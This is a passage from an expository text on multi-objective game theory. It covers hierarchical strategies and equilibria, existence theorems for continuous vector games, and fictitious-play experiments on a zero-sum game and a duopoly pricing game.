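A continuous game also has mixed strategies, and these need a counterpart in the vector game. Since the continuous game's pure strategies correspond to mixed strategies in the vector game, its mixed strategies correspond to probability distributions over mixed strategies. Röpke and colleagues call these *hierarchical strategies*. Formally, a hierarchical strategy μᵢ is a Borel probability measure on player i's simplex of mixed strategies. Player i's utility is

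uᵢ(μ) = ∫ uᵢ(pᵢ(δ₁, …, δₙ)) dμ₁(δ₁) ⋯ dμₙ(δₙ).

We can picture each player drawing a mixed strategy once and using it for a long period. The player applies the utility function to the average payoffs within that period, as in SER. Before the draw, the player averages the utilities of the possible periods, as in ordinary expected utility theory.

| Continuous scalar game | Finite vector game under SER |
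|---|---|
| Pure strategy | Mixed strategy |
| Mixed strategy | Hierarchical strategy |
| Pure equilibrium | SER equilibrium |
| Mixed equilibrium | Hierarchical equilibrium |

We cannot generally reduce a hierarchical strategy to a mixed strategy by multiplying out the probabilities. In an example from Röpke and colleagues, both players have utility p₁² + p₂² and receive (3, 1) if their actions match and (1, 3) if they differ. Suppose the column player always chooses A. If the row player tosses a coin once and then always plays the chosen action, the average vector is (3, 1) or (1, 3), and either gives a utility of 10. If the row player tosses the coin every round, the average vector is (2, 2) and the utility is 8.

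Pure strategy equivalence implies that the last two rows of the table also match. The map φᵢ turns any distribution over strategies in one game into a distribution over strategies in the other, so that a set of mixed strategies in the vector game has the same probability as the corresponding set of strategies in the continuous game. Matching profiles give the same utilities, so the expected utilities are also the same.

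*Theorem* (Röpke and colleagues). Every MONFG with continuous utility functions has a hierarchical equilibrium.

The proof translates the MONFG into a continuous game, which has a mixed equilibrium by Glicksberg's theorem. The matching profile in the MONFG is a hierarchical equilibrium.

Glicksberg's theorem covers games with finitely many players. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) extends it to infinitely many players with compact strategy sets, if the payoffs are bounded and continuous in the product topology. Roughly, this continuity means that all but finitely many of the other players have a negligible effect on each player's payoff. The theorem on hierarchical equilibria extends in the same way.

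Hierarchical strategies can be complicated, since they may spread probability over infinitely many mixed strategies. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* notes the same difficulty for mixed equilibria of continuous games. The difficulty disappears if the utility functions are polynomials. The translated game is then *separable*, which means that every payoff is a finite sum of products of functions that each depend on one player's strategy. According to *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (2007), a separable game has an equilibrium in which each player mixes at most m + 1 pure strategies, where m is the number of nonconstant functions of that player's strategy that appear in the payoffs. For example, if the payoffs are quadratic in a player's probability x, only x and x² appear, so m is 2 and three mixed strategies are enough.

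### An equilibrium for the two-action game

In the earlier two-action game, both players have utility p₁² + p₂² and no SER equilibrium exists. If each player tosses a fair coin once to decide whether to play A or B throughout, the four pairs of actions are equally likely. Each player's utility is 4 in two of them and 1 in the other two, so each player's expected utility is 2.5.

To check that this is a hierarchical equilibrium, we only have to consider deviations to a single mixed strategy, because a hierarchical strategy's expected utility is an average over the mixed strategies it might select. If player 1 instead chooses A with probability x in every round, player 1's utility is

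- 4x² + (1 − x)² if player 2 has drawn A;
- x² + 4(1 − x)² if player 2 has drawn B.

The average is 2.5(x² + (1 − x)²), which reaches its maximum of 2.5 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The same calculation for player 2 gives 2.5(y² + (1 − y)²), where y is the probability that player 2 chooses A. Neither player can gain by deviating.

The probabilities are the same as in the game's ESR equilibrium. More generally, when all utility functions are convex, every ESR equilibrium becomes a hierarchical equilibrium if each player draws an action once and keeps it. Convexity implies that a mixed strategy's utility is at most the average utility of its actions, both against any fixed actions of the others and on average over their draws. A player who deviates to a mixed strategy therefore gets at most what that strategy would give under ESR, where no deviation is profitable. So for convex utilities, we can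 find a hierarchical equilibrium by solving the finite trade-off game.

Convexity is not always necessary. In the (Im)balancing act, the column player's utility p₁ · p₂ is not convex, but the game still has a hierarchical equilibrium. The row player draws L or R with equal probability and keeps the result, while the column player always chooses M. The row player's utility is then 10, the highest possible against M. If the column player's choices average c, the column player's expected utility is 3 − c², so M is a best reply.

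### When commitment makes sense

After the draws in the two-action game, one player always has a utility of 1 and could get 4 by switching actions. The equilibrium therefore holds only if neither player can revise their strategy after seeing how the other plays. Röpke and colleagues suggest auctions as an application. A bidder may have to give an automated auctioneer a mixed strategy in advance, and the auctioneer then runs many rounds without further instructions.

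If the players draw new actions every month, the figure of 2.5 also requires them to evaluate each month's average payoffs separately and then average those utilities. If they care instead about their average payoffs over many years, their utility approaches its SER value of only 1.125.

Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs uses the same probabilities in this game but gives each player a utility of 2.25. Suppose player 1 always chooses A. If player 2 draws an action once for the whole period, player 1 receives an average vector of (2, 0) or (1, 0), with utility 4 or 1, for an average utility of 2.5. In an equilibrium in beliefs, player 1 first averages the two vectors to get (1.5, 0), which has utility 2.25. The two concepts differ in whether a player averages over the opponent's choices before or after applying the utility function.

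Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, study a similar commitment problem for people who misjudge probabilities, such as by giving too much weight to small ones. In their example, Alice prefers a 34% chance of $20,000 to a 17% chance of $30,000. But she would rather have a random draw that gives her the second gamble with probability 1/17, and the first otherwise, than either gamble alone, because the draw includes a 1% chance of $30,000, which she overweights. If the draw selects the second gamble, she will want to switch to the first.

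To carry out the plan, Alice needs a trusted person or device to make the draw and act on it without further input from her. Phade and Anantharam call a randomised strategy carried out this way a *black-box strategy*. They show that some finite games have no equilibrium in black-box strategies. In their example, player 2 is willing to randomise only if player 1 chooses the second action with probability ½. But as player 2's strategy changes, player 1's best choice of this probability jumps from 0 to 0.996, so it is never ½.

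An equilibrium does exist if players can be uncertain about which black-box strategy an opponent is using. In the example, player 2 believes that player 1 uses the probabilities 0 and 0.996 about equally often, for an average of ½. Phade and Anantharam prove that every finite game with such players has an equilibrium of this kind. The players average over their uncertainty about one another before evaluating the result, so the concept is closer to Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs than to a hierarchical equilibrium.

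### Learning equilibria by fictitious play

Röpke and colleagues tested whether an algorithm for vector games could find equilibria of continuous games. They adapted *fictitious play*, in which players repeatedly reply to the average of their opponent's past behaviour. In each round, both players

1. calculate how often the opponent has chosen each action so far;
2. find a mixed strategy that maximises SER against those frequencies;
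3. draw an action from that strategy and add it to the record.

The second step can require a global optimisation algorithm, because the only best reply under SER may be a mixed strategy.

The first test used a zero-sum game from Parrilo. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from [−1, 1], and player 1 receives

2xy² − x² − y.

Player 1's best reply is x = y². When x is positive, player 2's best reply is the smaller of 1/(4x) and 1. The two replies meet where x³ = 1/16, which gives the equilibrium (0.397, 0.630). There is no other equilibrium, because if x were zero or negative, player 2 would choose y = 1, and player 1 would then want x = 1.

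Röpke and colleagues translated the game into an identity game with two actions per player, one for each end of the interval. At the equilibrium, player 1 plays the action that stands for 1 with a probability of about 0.698, and player 2 does so with a probability of about 0.815. In 1,000 trials of 200 rounds each, the players were on average close to the equilibrium after about 100 rounds and kept moving closer.

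The second test used a pricing game from Judd, Renner and Schmedders (2012), in *Finding all pure-strategy equilibria in games with continuous strategies*. Two firms produce different goods at a unit cost of 1. Each has loyal customers, who buy 50 − p units at a price of p. There are also 2,700 customers who want some of both goods and are sensitive to price. If the firms charge p and r, these customers buy

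2700 · p⁻³ · (p⁻² + r⁻²)^(−½)

units from the firm that charges p. A firm can charge a low price to attract these shared customers or a high price to earn more from its loyal ones.

Judd and colleagues rewrote the first-order conditions as polynomial equations and found all 62 solutions, of which nine were real and positive. Four of these satisfied the second-order conditions, but only two were equilibria: (2.168, 25.157) and the same prices reversed. The low-price firm earns 724.3 and the high-price firm earns 609.0.

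The other two candidates fail. At (1.757, 1.757), each firm earns 504.6, but either could earn 607.3 by raising its own price to about 25.2. At (22.987, 22.987), each firm earns 673.4 and neither can gain from a small change in its own price, but either could earn roughly 724 by cutting it to about 2.17.

Prices in this game have no upper limit, so the strategy sets are not compact. Röpke and colleagues therefore restricted prices to an interval before translating the game. They first used prices from 1 to 30, again with 1,000 trials of 200 rounds. After about 150 rounds, the firms consistently played one of the two equilibria, and random choices early in each trial largely determined which one.

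They then raised the minimum price to 4, which excluded both equilibria. Every trial quickly converged to (22.987, 22.987). This is an equilibrium of the restricted game, because a firm can no longer cut its price to 2.17 and charging 4 would earn it only about 637, but it is a false equilibrium of the original game. Röpke and colleagues point out that the firms' total profit there is 1,346.8, higher than the 1,333.3 at either true equilibrium, so the result might interest someone designing rules for a market.

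Any minimum price between about 3.3 and 22.987, not just 4, makes this pair of prices a false equilibrium. This range comes from calculating a firm's profit at low prices when its rival charges 22.987. With a minimum of 3, the false equilibrium would not appear, because a firm could earn more (about 689) by charging 3.

The interval from 1 to 30 is safe because it contains every best reply. A price below 1 loses money on each unit, and raising the price beyond 25.5 lowers the profit from both kinds of customer. For other games, a suitable interval may be hard to find in advance, but we can check a result afterwards by holding one player's strategy fixed and searching the other player's full strategy set for a better reply, as Judd and colleagues did with their four candidates.

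More fundamentally, the algorithm can find only pure equilibria of the continuous game. It records how often each action occurs, which does not distinguish a player who always chooses the middle of an interval from one who chooses each end half the time. The equilibrium depends on this distinction in the earlier game where player 1 wants two numbers to be far apart and player 2 wants them close together.

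The pricing game has the same problem for some market sizes. Judd and colleagues found that it has no pure equilibrium when the number of shared customers is between 3,021 and 3,317. In that range, the translated game has no SER equilibrium for the algorithm to find, although it does have a hierarchical one.

According to Röpke and colleagues, their algorithm needs less memory because it stores one count per action, while an earlier version of fictitious play for continuous games stores a growing list of past strategies. But this saving comes from keeping only an average, which does not require a vector game. In both tests, the translation is linear, and the best-reply step maximises the original payoff over the original interval. A player could therefore store the opponent's average price directly, without drawing one of the two end points in each round. The tests confirm that the translation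 works, but not that it makes continuous games easier to solve.

Other methods represent mixed strategies directly. *DiffNash* (2026) does this with diffusion models, which are neural networks that turn random noise into samples from a learned distribution. It applies them mainly to two-player zero-sum games in which each action consists of many continuous variables.

### Continuous strategies and vector payoffs together

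The existence theorem for SER carries over to games with both features, with the set of probability measures Mᵢ in place of the simplex.

*Theorem.* If every player in a continuous vector game maximises SER and has a continuous quasi-concave utility function, the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

The proof applies the Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem to the game in which player i chooses μᵢ from Mᵢ and receives uᵢ(vᵢ(μ)), where vᵢ(μ) is the expected payoff vector. As in the proof of Glicksberg's theorem, Mᵢ is compact and convex and expected payoffs are continuous, so uᵢ(vᵢ(μ)) is continuous. As in a finite game, it is also quasi-concave in μᵢ, because vᵢ(μ) is linear in μᵢ and uᵢ is quasi-concave. This game therefore has a pure equilibrium, which is a mixed-strategy SER equilibrium of the original game.

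The result therefore follows directly from the 1952 theorems of Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg. Röpke and colleagues' result for finite games is the special case in which every Sᵢ is finite.

The objectives themselves can have any continuous shape. Suppose two players choose x and y from [0, 1] and receive

v₁ = ( x² + y, (1 − x)² ), v₂ = ( y² + x, (1 − y)² ),

and each player's utility is the smaller of the two components. For a given average of x², player 1 gets the most of the second objective by choosing only 0 and 1. If player 1 chooses 1 with probability a and player 2 chooses 1 with probability b, player 1's expected vector is (a + b, 1 − a). The best reply makes these components equal, so a = (1 − b)/2. By symmetry, b = (1 − a)/2. The only SER equilibrium is therefore a = b = ⅓, where each player has a utility of ⅔. If the players could not randomise, the equilibrium would be x = y =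 ⅓, with the same average choices but a utility of only 4/9.

In this example, each player mixes two pure strategies. More generally, if the payoff vectors are polynomials in the players' strategies, there is an SER equilibrium in which every player mixes finitely many pure strategies. Because the payoffs are polynomials, the expected payoff vectors depend on a player's mixed strategy only through finitely many averages, such as those of x and x². By the result on separable games, we can replace each equilibrium strategy with a finite mixture that has the same averages.

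Players do not need to randomise at all if

- the strategy sets are compact convex subsets of Euclidean space;
- every objective is concave in the player's own strategy;
- each utility function is continuous and quasi-concave, and never falls when a component rises.

Under these conditions, the utility is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy, so an equilibrium exists when players can deviate only to pure strategies. A player gains nothing by deviating to a mixed strategy either, because replacing a mixed strategy with its average never lowers any objective. The duopoly in which each firm's utility is min{profit, revenue/3} meets all these conditions.

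Without quasi-concave utilities, an SER equilibrium may not exist. For example, the (Im)balancing act still has none when both players can choose any number in [−1, 1] instead of only −1, 0 and 1, because the average choices r and c still determine the utilities and the earlier argument applies. But every continuous vector game with continuous utilities has a hierarchical equilibrium, in which each player i draws a measure from Mᵢ. Glicksberg's theorem applies to the game whose pure strategies are these measures, because Mᵢ is a compact metric space under weak* convergence.

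A continuous vector game under SER therefore always has an equivalent continuous scalar game. But if some Sᵢ is infinite, we cannot translate that scalar game back into a finite vector game. The set Mᵢ then contains simplices of every finite dimension, so it is not homeomorphic to the set of mixed strategies over any finite list of actions.
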